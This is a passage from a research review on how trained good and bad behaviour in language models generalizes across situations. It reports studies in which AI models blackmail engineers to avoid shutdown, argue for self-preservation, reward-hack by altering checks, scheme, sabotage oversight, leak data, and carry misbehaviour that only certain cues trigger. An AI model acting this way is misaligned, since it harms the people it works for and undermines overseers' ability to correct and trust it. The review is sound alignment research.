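None of these methods can prove that a network follows a general rule. Testing a network on unusual inputs can show that it doesn't follow a proposed rule, but a network that passes may still fail on other inputs. Probes show only that information is present in the network, and ablations show only that a component matters for the inputs tested.

Internal evidence is most useful when it suggests where to test next. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that might infer gender from a person's profession or might represent gender directly. Researchers can reproduce the evidence for both explanations, so they can decide between them only by testing inputs for which the two predict different translations, perhaps a sentence about a male nurse. Held-out alignment audits apply the same principle to a model's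 dispositions by examining its conduct in situations that its training did not cover.

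## How far does training in good behavior carry to new situations?

Training in good behavior carries over to many new situations, but seldom completely. In recent experiments it carried further when the training data contained a principle or a reason as well as examples. A new situation may differ from training in its topic, its format or the temptation the model faces, and most of the tests below change only some of these.

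### The simplest case: a boxed answer

The simplest experiment tests a formatting habit rather than a disposition. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) wanted a model that puts every final answer in a box. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen3-4B on 150 elementary math problems whose solutions ended with a boxed answer, then tested it in seven other areas, including gift ideas, factual questions and technical help.

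The model boxed only 10.3% of its answers to non-math questions. The math examples in training fit two rules equally well, "box every answer" and "box the answers to math problems", and the model mostly learned the narrower one.

The researchers then began every training solution with the same sentence, which said that the model always puts its final answer in a box. After this training, the model boxed 94.5% of its answers outside math. It seems to learn to write the sentence, and then tends to act consistently with what it has just written. The rate was similar (97.4%) when training skipped the boxed part of each solution, so that the model never practiced boxing directly.

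De la Fuente and Conmy call this sentence a reason, but it states the general rule that the examples left open and doesn't justify boxing. The rule can't fully explain the improvement, because an irrelevant sentence also helped. When every solution began with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model boxed 62.5% of its answers outside math. A promise to put full effort into every question produced 44.5%, and other irrelevant sentences produced 21.5 to 24.7%. The researchers can't explain this, but they note that the "larger set" sentence may encourage the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer. More than half of the improvement from the stated rule therefore appeared without the rule, which is a reason for caution about experiments that credit reasons without testing irrelevant text.

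They also tried two richer behaviors on a similar model, one of which was concern for animals. The training answers gave the same practical advice for different reasons. For example, an answer might recommend moving a harmless spider outdoors because it might be able to suffer, or because killing it makes a mess. The model showed more concern for animals on new prompts after training on answers that cited the animal's possible suffering.

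The other behavior was self-preservation, in which the model argues against its own shutdown. Across 36 simulated conversations, it was strongest when the training answers explained most fully why the model's continued operation mattered. So reasons can strengthen unwanted dispositions as well as good ones. In both experiments, the comparison answers still contained practical reasons, so neither experiment compared answers that gave reasons with answers that gave none, only answers that gave different kinds of reasons.

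### From chats to acting with tools

A much larger gap of this kind appeared in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In 2025 the company tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could use tools and had an opportunity to act unethically. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to the models' safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The good behavior the models learned in those chats did not fully carry over to situations where they could use tools.

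The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like those in the tests. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. In every transcript, the AI resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

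The second attempt used the same kind of scenario but better answers. While generating them, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to respect established rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new answers, the model again passed up the opportunity to misbehave, but it more often explained its ethical obligations. Training on the best of these datasets reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and expanding the data to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

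In the third dataset, by contrast, users described dilemmas of their own and the AI gave advice. In one conversation, a security specialist for a power grid asked whether automated defenses should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declined to choose a threshold, explained why the operators should make that decision, and suggested ways to speed up approvals. The AI had nothing at stake in these conversations and took no actions. Yet 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misbehavior as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

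Training on advice also helped across a wider range of situations. On an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misconduct in varied situations, the model trained on advice showed less misaligned behavior overall than the models trained on either amount of test-like data. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. Training on situations like those in a test can therefore make the test less useful, because a good score no longer indicates how the model behaves elsewhere.

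The comparison doesn't show that training far from the test is better in itself, because the advice answers had also gone through an extra step. Claude rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal.

The advice was also closer to the test than it looks. The procedure for generating the dilemmas began with a summary of the behavior that worried Anthropic, an AI willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The test changed the format and put the AI itself under pressure, but the relevant principles were close to those in the training data.

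A smaller experiment suggests that some of the original gap came from the format alone. Kutasov and colleagues took chat-based training exercises and left the users' requests unchanged, but added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request and made the background instructions more varied. With these changes, scores on the dilemma tests improved somewhat faster during training, even though the exercises still never required the model to act on its own.

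### What a model does where training has gaps

Kutasov and colleagues propose that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining in situations its safety training didn't cover. Pretraining text includes many science fiction stories about AI systems that deceive or resist people. A prompt about an AI that is about to lose its job may look like the start of such a story, and the model continues it with the AI deceiving or resisting people.

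The researchers tested this by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the prompt called the AI Claude than when it used other, randomly chosen names. This fits the hypothesis, since safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, and another name might lead it to draw on other characters. It also means some of the good behavior depended on a detail that should make no ethical difference. But misbehavior was still fairly common under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

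If expectations learned in pretraining cause the misbehavior, changing them should reduce it. The researchers further trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI characters who behave well. The stories weren't written about blackmail or the other test scenarios. The researchers then gave the same general chat training to this model and to a comparison model that hadn't been trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

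A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers aren't sure what makes the stories work. Many portray a character with good "mental health", who sets boundaries and stays calm in difficult conversations, but any story about a kind and ethical AI might have the same effect.

A model could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To test this, the researchers compared models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests they had learned more than the wording. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training on more documents could improve recall and behavior separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so they had not fully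 adopted the character they could describe.

Two other explanations attribute the misbehavior more directly to training. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have spread from training in skills such as coding. Kutasov and colleagues argue against both by pointing out that behavior improved further when they continued with reinforcement learning, even in a model that had seen none of the special documents. Because that reinforcement learning used only exercises meant to reduce harmful behavior, the improvement is good evidence against the first explanation but weak evidence against the second.

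In the same run, models that had trained on the documents before reinforcement learning still did better than the comparison model afterward.

### Documents before examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) shows more directly how documents can determine what a model learns from examples. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and here it consists of training on synthetic documents that discuss the spec.

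Their first experiment used preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might hold these preferences because the preferred cheeses are affordable, because they are American, or for no further reason. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of the cheese preferences.

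Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable options in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. None of these topics appeared in the cheese examples. The documents had determined which of several possible rules the model learned from the examples, much as the added sentence did in the boxing experiment. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and cheese examples together.

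The second experiment used the kind of workplace dilemma in which Claude had failed. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges in a chat, whereas in the test the model had tools and worked as a company's email agent. It discovered from long documents that it might be replaced, and it could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee, an option it had to notice for itself. To behave well, it had to accept being replaced. The subject wasn't new, though, because the spec covered self-preservation in detail and even drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

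| Model | Misbehavior before training | After examples with written reasoning | After documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, training on examples with written reasoning eventually brought misbehavior close to zero. Training on documents and examples together had done the same with about a tenth as many examples. Once both methods were near zero, the test was too easy to distinguish them.

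They also compared three specs with the same five core rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many more detailed rules. Both longer specs led to better behavior than the bare rules, but the explanations seemed better than the detailed rules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this occurred in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

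Good behavior that transfers to a new situation may not last. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of the trained Qwen3-32B models and trained them further on harmless general questions, answered by the original Qwen3-32B. The model trained only on examples lost up to 88% of its improvement on the dilemmas, while the model trained on documents before examples lost at most 39%. They ran this only once for each model, so the exact figures could easily change, but the difference is large.

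### Rewarding good traits across many subjects

OpenAI used a much wider range of tests to measure transfer in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The conversations covered twelve areas, including medicine, law, engineering and creative writing. In one, a user wanted a last-minute software update on 620 warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter for a visitor, and the model earned a reward for proposing a safer way to do it. The researchers also trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation.

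The researchers then ran 53 tests that others had built for other purposes, with their own formats and grading methods. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. Some of the improvement was in avoiding deceptive use of tools, although the trait training hadn't specifically rewarded good behavior with tools.

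Their strictest experiment limited the special conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. One test checked whether the model would cheat on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large improvement but still a low score.

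Medical advice and programming both reward honesty about what the model doesn't know or hasn't done, though they look very different on the surface. In one of the health conversations, for example, the model earned reward for retracting a study it couldn't verify. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and consider it part of their hypothesis, since training can carry over this widely only if different kinds of good behavior share something.

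The improvement depended on what the model was rewarded for. Rewarding the traits significantly improved its results on seven of ten representative tests, but rewarding ordinary helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of them.

### How much of the gain is refusal?

A model can score well on many safety tests by refusing more often, which is a much simpler habit than honesty. OpenAI's trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in its alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%.

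Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked at prompts that neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110. However, seven of the 20 tests measured traits that the training had directly rewarded. Gains on the other thirteen averaged only about 0.06 and varied greatly, as these six tests show.

| Score on prompts that neither model refused | Comparison model | Trained model |
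|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.145 | 0.364 |
| Medical questions | 0.338 | 0.417 |
| Avoiding deceptive tool use | 0.050 | 0.122 |
| Following OpenAI's model spec | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| Not scheming | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| No deception in written reasoning | 0.613 | 0.610 |

Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate. The scheming and tool-use tests come from Schoen and colleagues' 2025 work, which stress-tested deliberative alignment as a way to train models not to scheme. OpenAI's trait training separately tests whether more general training can improve such behavior. In another analysis by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model's rate of misaligned behavior fell from 68.0% to 39.4% on the scheming test and from 91.3% to 67.8% on the tool-use test. Refusal may be the right response in some of these situations, so the reductions can be real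 improvements even if they come from refusals. But the scores in the table suggest that the model's behavior on the scheming test hardly changed when it attempted the task instead of refusing.

Another possibility is that the model learned to recognize tests and behave well during them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's models, which should make them harder to recognize as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was 3.6 points instead of 9.1. The whole effect is therefore unlikely to be confined to artificial tests, though the smaller gain means part of it could be.

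The trained model's average score on health tests also fell less when a prompt told it to act as a bad medical adviser. It fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, while the comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A prompt to act as a careful adviser helped both models about equally. So the training made the model harder to push toward bad advice without making it less responsive to good instructions.

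### Is good behavior one thing?

If a single underlying tendency produced all kinds of good behavior, a model that does well on one alignment test should also do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 tests by comparing how each pair of tests ranked the models. The average correlation between rankings was 0.107, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

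This is more than chance would produce, since randomly shuffled scores gave averages between about −0.02 and 0.03. The researchers take it as a sign that the tests share some structure. But the relationship is so weak that, for a typical pair of tests, a model's rank on one barely helps predict its rank on the other. Some of the agreement may also come from general ability, and the average fell to 0.063 when the researchers adjusted for it.

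Some tests are more closely correlated. For example, the models' combined score on the beneficial traits correlated at 0.84 with a separate test of deception. The pattern looks more like several groups of related behaviors than one general quality of being aligned.

The weak average is consistent with the gains from training. Released models differ in many ways that could affect one test and not another, while the experiment changed only one part of the training. A single change can improve many behaviors at once even if those behaviors vary separately among existing models.

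### From one kind of harm to others

Training a model to respond well to one kind of harmful request can also make it safer on others. In emergent misalignment, narrow training in bad behavior spreads to other situations. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the reverse in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had learned only to be helpful and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then trained it on 500 ordinary requests and 500 harmful ones with good responses.

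The harmful requests covered many categories in the "broad" versions but only either harassment or illegal acts in the "narrow" versions. Because one request can belong to several categories, the researchers removed harassment requests that also involved weapons and requests about illegal acts that also involved misinformation. They then tested the narrow models on harmful requests in general and on these excluded categories.

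Even the least safe narrow model gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original, but it still responded harmfully to more than a third of the requests. The narrow models were also less safe than the broad versions of the same models, so the training carried over to other categories, but not completely.

This is a smaller step than the one from chats to tools. Training and test both consisted of direct requests for help with something harmful, and declining was a good response to nearly all of them. A model that learned the simple rule "don't help with harmful requests" would do well across categories without any deeper understanding of ethics.

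To look for more than that, Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the good responses with four different constitutions. One judged actions by their consequences, one by moral duties, and one by the virtues of a good character. The fourth told the AI to serve people and defer to them. The researchers then asked the models whether they would agree with statements about ethics that had not been part of the training.

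The models mostly agreed with the theory behind their own training responses. Even the narrow models trained on consequentialist responses agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty. These models had learned some of the moral outlook behind their five hundred training responses about harassment or crime, as well as a habit of declining. The results were less clear for the deferential constitution, partly because one version of the model trained on it hedged so much.

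The best constitution also depended on how far the test was from the training. Among the broad models, the one trained on virtues was the safest overall, but when the training covered only harassment, the consequentialist model was the safest. After training only on illegal acts, the consequentialist model did worse on misinformation than the models trained on duty or virtue, although the broad versions of all three had done equally well on it. A developer who compares methods only on the kinds of requests covered in training could therefore choose one that carries over less well to new kinds.

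### Obeying limits on a different task

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) describes a case where training on one task only partly protected another. Shen used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as an agent. The agent could always finish its tasks without breaking their explicit rules, but breaking a rule could earn more reward than any honest strategy.

The training task was to repair software and certify that it worked. An agent could cheat by changing the checks or by submitting an outdated report. One version of the agent received rewards only for its task score, while another lost a fixed amount of reward whenever it broke a rule. On this task, the first version broke a rule in all 48 attempts and the second in none.

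The excluded task was to distribute resources over several periods without exceeding an authorized total. Its goal, available actions and rule all differed from those of the other tasks. It shared only the requirement that an agent respect a stated limit when ignoring it would be advantageous. The table gives the results for new versions of this task, with 62 attempts by each agent. A violation counts as profitable if it earned more than any honest strategy could.

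| On the excluded task | Before training | Reward for the task only | Penalty for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 32.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| All violations | 62.9% | 74.2% | 62.9% |

The rate of profitable violations was 27.4% with the penalty and 45.2% without it, but most of this difference arose because training without the penalty made the agent worse than the original model. The agent trained with the penalty committed only slightly fewer profitable violations than the original model (17 instead of 20) and the same number of violations overall. The safety training had mainly prevented damage that ordinary training would have done, rather than teaching the agent to respect limits in general.

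Transfer in the other direction was stronger. Shen trained other agents on two tasks with limited resources and tested them on a release process in which the rules about evidence and approval changed partway through. The original model finished this process without breaking a rule in 67.2% of attempts. The figure fell to 53.1% after training without a penalty and rose to 89.1% after training with one, so here the agent trained with a penalty became more careful than the original model.

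When the release process also involved permission to use an outside vendor, and the owner withdrew that permission and later restored it with new limits, the corresponding figures were 42.2%, 45.3% and 56.3%. These agents had practiced respecting permission to use resources, yet even the agent trained with the penalty broke a rule or failed to finish in over 40% of attempts. Shen compared only one trained agent of each kind, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance differences between training runs.

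## How far does bad behavior learned in one domain spread?

Bad behavior learned in one domain can spread to many unrelated ones, but it usually appears less often in those domains than in the one where the model learned it. Sometimes it appears only when a prompt resembles the training examples. Most of the evidence comes from research on this kind of spread, which is called emergent misalignment.

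Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterward, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts.

Two control experiments helped narrow down the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security course. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone couldn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the assistant's apparent intentions matter, because the second control gave it an innocent reason for writing flawed code.

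The spread was far from complete. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding, the training context.

Later experiments showed that an innocent purpose, as in the second control, doesn't always prevent the spread. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated that control with GPT-4.1, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when they presented the same questions as preparation for a class. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf found 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on the original insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational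 version.

### Signs of a single switch

Other kinds of bad training data have the same effect as insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers didn't. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked for quick ways to make money, and the model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

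Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The model learned only from scores for its own answers and had no malicious examples to imitate. The researchers take this as a sign that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

They looked for such a representation by splitting GPT-4o's internal signals into features, each responding to a particular kind of text. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and it was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did something similar with four open models in *Data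 Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting single features made misaligned models behave nearly normally again.

Nadaf found a comparable structure in the Qwen model before any bad training. A few directions in the model's internal signals distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and they overlapped strongly across four unrelated fields. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the blocked model didn't learn the narrow bad behavior either, so this experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behavior without the misalignment spreading.

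All of this looks like one broad switch that narrow training turns on. A single switch should change different kinds of misbehavior together, however, and that is only roughly true. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They left out test questions from the training domain and expressed each change as

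shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Both extremes have possible technical explanations. Ministral also lost some general ability, which can lower its scores, and the fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of Qwen3.8-27B than of the other models.

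The standard eight questions from Betley's study were a good guide to the overall amount of misalignment but not to its kind. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Deception varied the most. In Gemma-4-31B, for example, it shifted by 0.425, while the model's average shift was 0.079. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

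### Why a narrow lesson is harder to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, which would fit its training data as well as learning to give bad advice in general. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found the narrow solution hard to learn because the general one is more efficient and more stable. Their argument resembles Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking by circuit efficiency, except that here the general solution is harmful.

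A narrow solution probably needs an extra condition, such as "only if the question is medical". When every training example is medical, learning that condition does not reduce the training loss.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for a narrower solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run produced a model that behaved much better outside finance while fitting the training data equally well. In most of their experiments, misalignment outside the training domain grew as the model fitted its training data more closely. These results are consistent with Soligo's, but changing the learning-rate schedule is only one way to steer training toward a different solution.

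### Predicting the spread from the training domain

Misbehavior in the training domain might predict misbehavior elsewhere if the two grow together. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. To make a model unsafe, they trained it on dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They then tested it on new questions about both subjects and on questions about cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. To make a model sycophantic, they trained it to agree with users' false beliefs about either law or medicine, then tested it on both subjects and on finance, security and sports.

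They repeated the training with many different settings, including learning rates that differed by a factor of up to a million. Each trained model had an inside rate, the share of bad answers in its training domain, and an outside rate for each other domain. The two rates approximately followed

probit(outside rate) = a + b × probit(inside rate).

The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area under it to the left. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The slope b measures how quickly the outside rate changes with the inside rate, and the intercept a sets the outside rate when the inside rate is 50%.

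Suppose the intercept is −0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and the inside rate is 90%, which has a probit of 1.28. With a slope of 0.63, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.31, which corresponds to an outside rate of about 62%. With a slope of 0.37, it is −0.03, which corresponds to about 49%. The table shows the same calculation for other inside rates.

| Inside rate | Outside rate at slope 0.63 | Outside rate at slope 0.37 |
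|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |

Both slopes come from training on medical advice and testing on home repairs. Changing only a model's first three layers produced the higher slope, and changing only its last three produced the lower one.

When training could change all layers, one line per pair of domains fitted all five models well. For the 14 pairs in the main analysis, each line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the outside rates (R² ≥ 0.9). Most training settings moved a model along the line rather than off it. For instance, changing the strength of weight decay in the largest Qwen model changed the slope by at most 0.13. Adjusting such settings can reduce the spread, but mainly by making the model learn less of the behavior.

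To test whether the lines could predict results for a new model, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe behavior and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both, so part of the gap in R² may come from a difference in how much the rates varied. In 7 of the 50 tests of unsafe behavior, the line's predictions were less accurate than using the fifth model's average outside rate every time.

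OLMo-3-7B was an exception. When it was trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, a large increase in dangerous sports advice led to only a small increase in dangerous medical advice. Its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

The rates also depend on the definition of bad behavior. With the stricter grading method from Betley's study, the highest inside rate fell from 98% to 25% and the highest outside rate was 17.5%, although the rates still followed a line. Much of what spread was therefore careless advice rather than the malice that made emergent misalignment famous. In both training and testing, a person asked for advice, so the law doesn't predict what a model will do when it acts with tools.

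### Training only the later layers

Restricting training to the last three layers had a larger effect than any of the ordinary settings. For unsafe behavior, it gave a lower slope than training only the first three layers in all ten pairs of domains. But a lower slope doesn't always mean less spread. In the table above, the lower slope gives a higher outside rate when the inside rate is 10%.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compared models whose inside rates differed by at most two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the outside rate by a median of about 2 points. But when both models had inside rates of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points, and the outside rate was lower in 94% of these comparisons. So a narrower solution is possible even for a behavior that the model has learned well.

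The reason is still unclear. When the researchers added an "unsafe" signal to one layer at a time, the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the effect didn't decline steadily toward the later layers. So how easily a signal triggers the behavior in a layer doesn't explain which layers should be trained to contain it.

For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and rates were about as high outside the training domain as inside it. The researchers suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily. One possible reason is that the behavior follows a simple rule. In the published examples, a user states a mistaken belief and the assistant agrees with it. Agreeing with what the user believes works in every domain, so a question about finance may not be a new situation for a model that learned the rule on questions about law.

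### What chat training repaired after reward hacking

A model can also learn bad behavior by accident, when it finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, and findings differ on how far it spreads. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for it on real programming tasks and found no broad misalignment, but the model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

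In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a wider spread in a setup based on the company's real training process. After a model learned to hack its rewards, it also misbehaved in other situations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the researchers then gave such models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from the chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, where the model carried out tasks rather than just answering questions.

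The safety training seems to have suppressed the bad behavior mainly in situations like those it covered, rather than everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that good behavior from chat training did not fully carry over to situations with tools. However, the 70% is the worst result, and behavior may have improved more on other agentic tests.

In Dixit's experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, bad behavior spread unevenly across agentic tests. The training data were about 1,000 artificial records of agents using tools, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. After training, the model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of attempts, up from 4.6%, but showed no scheming in a separate set of tests. Deleting the harmful actions from the records only reduced the leaking rate to 24.6%. When the records had been harmless from the start, the rate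 was 15.5%. Each main test used a single prompt, so other wordings could give different results.

MacDiarmid's team had more success with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behavior. When the prompt allows reward hacking, learning to do it is less likely to make the model dishonest in general. The method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude. But the tests left out the added instruction, so they didn't measure how the model would behave if a later prompt resembled it.

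### Misbehavior behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that several common remedies can leave misbehavior that such a cue still triggers. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same request, the rate was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the training examples were insecure code.

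The cue that triggers misaligned behavior can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user wrote about being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Repairing a model after the bad training seems to work better, but standard tests can overstate the result. OpenAI brought a model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports very fast repairs at first, but traces them largely to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. Dubiński and colleagues repaired GPT-4o with 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterward, its misalignment rate was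 near zero on ordinary questions and about ten times as high with the coding cue, though still only 0.41%.

Inoculation prompts can become cues too. One group of GPT-4.1 models was trained on data that would normally make them claim to be Hitler, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models rarely or never made the claim without an instruction, but they almost always did with the original one. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had this effect.

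In these experiments, the misbehavior appears only when prompts resemble the training context, but it then extends to many subjects. A coding cue, for example, can lead to harmful answers about subjects unrelated to code. This is possible because a model can learn a broad behavior that only certain prompts trigger.

### Clean data can create the boundary

Even harmless training data can cause this kind of conditional misbehavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, some bad and some clean. In the bad examples, an inoculation prompt told the assistant that its only goal was to pass the grading script, and the assistant exploited the grading of a small task. The clean examples paired similar tasks with a normal prompt and ordinary answers.

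When all the training examples were bad, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were bad, the figure was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under a normal prompt. The figures for the trained models come from the point in training with the most misalignment under the inoculation prompt, so the final models may have behaved better.

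A simpler experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. One copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Training a second copy on these lists alone never made it answer in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

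Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In Michael's lists, the request for numbers and the name always occur together, so the training could link German to either. Linking it to the request is easier, but ordinary conversations contain no such request, and no German appears. The other users' lists contain the same request without the trace of German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The strength of the behavior when the name appears in a conversation is

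L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q × n₂)),

where n₁ is the number of bad examples, n₂ the number of clean ones, and q their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the request and to the name. The researchers' illustration sets a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 bad examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1), it is 0.76.

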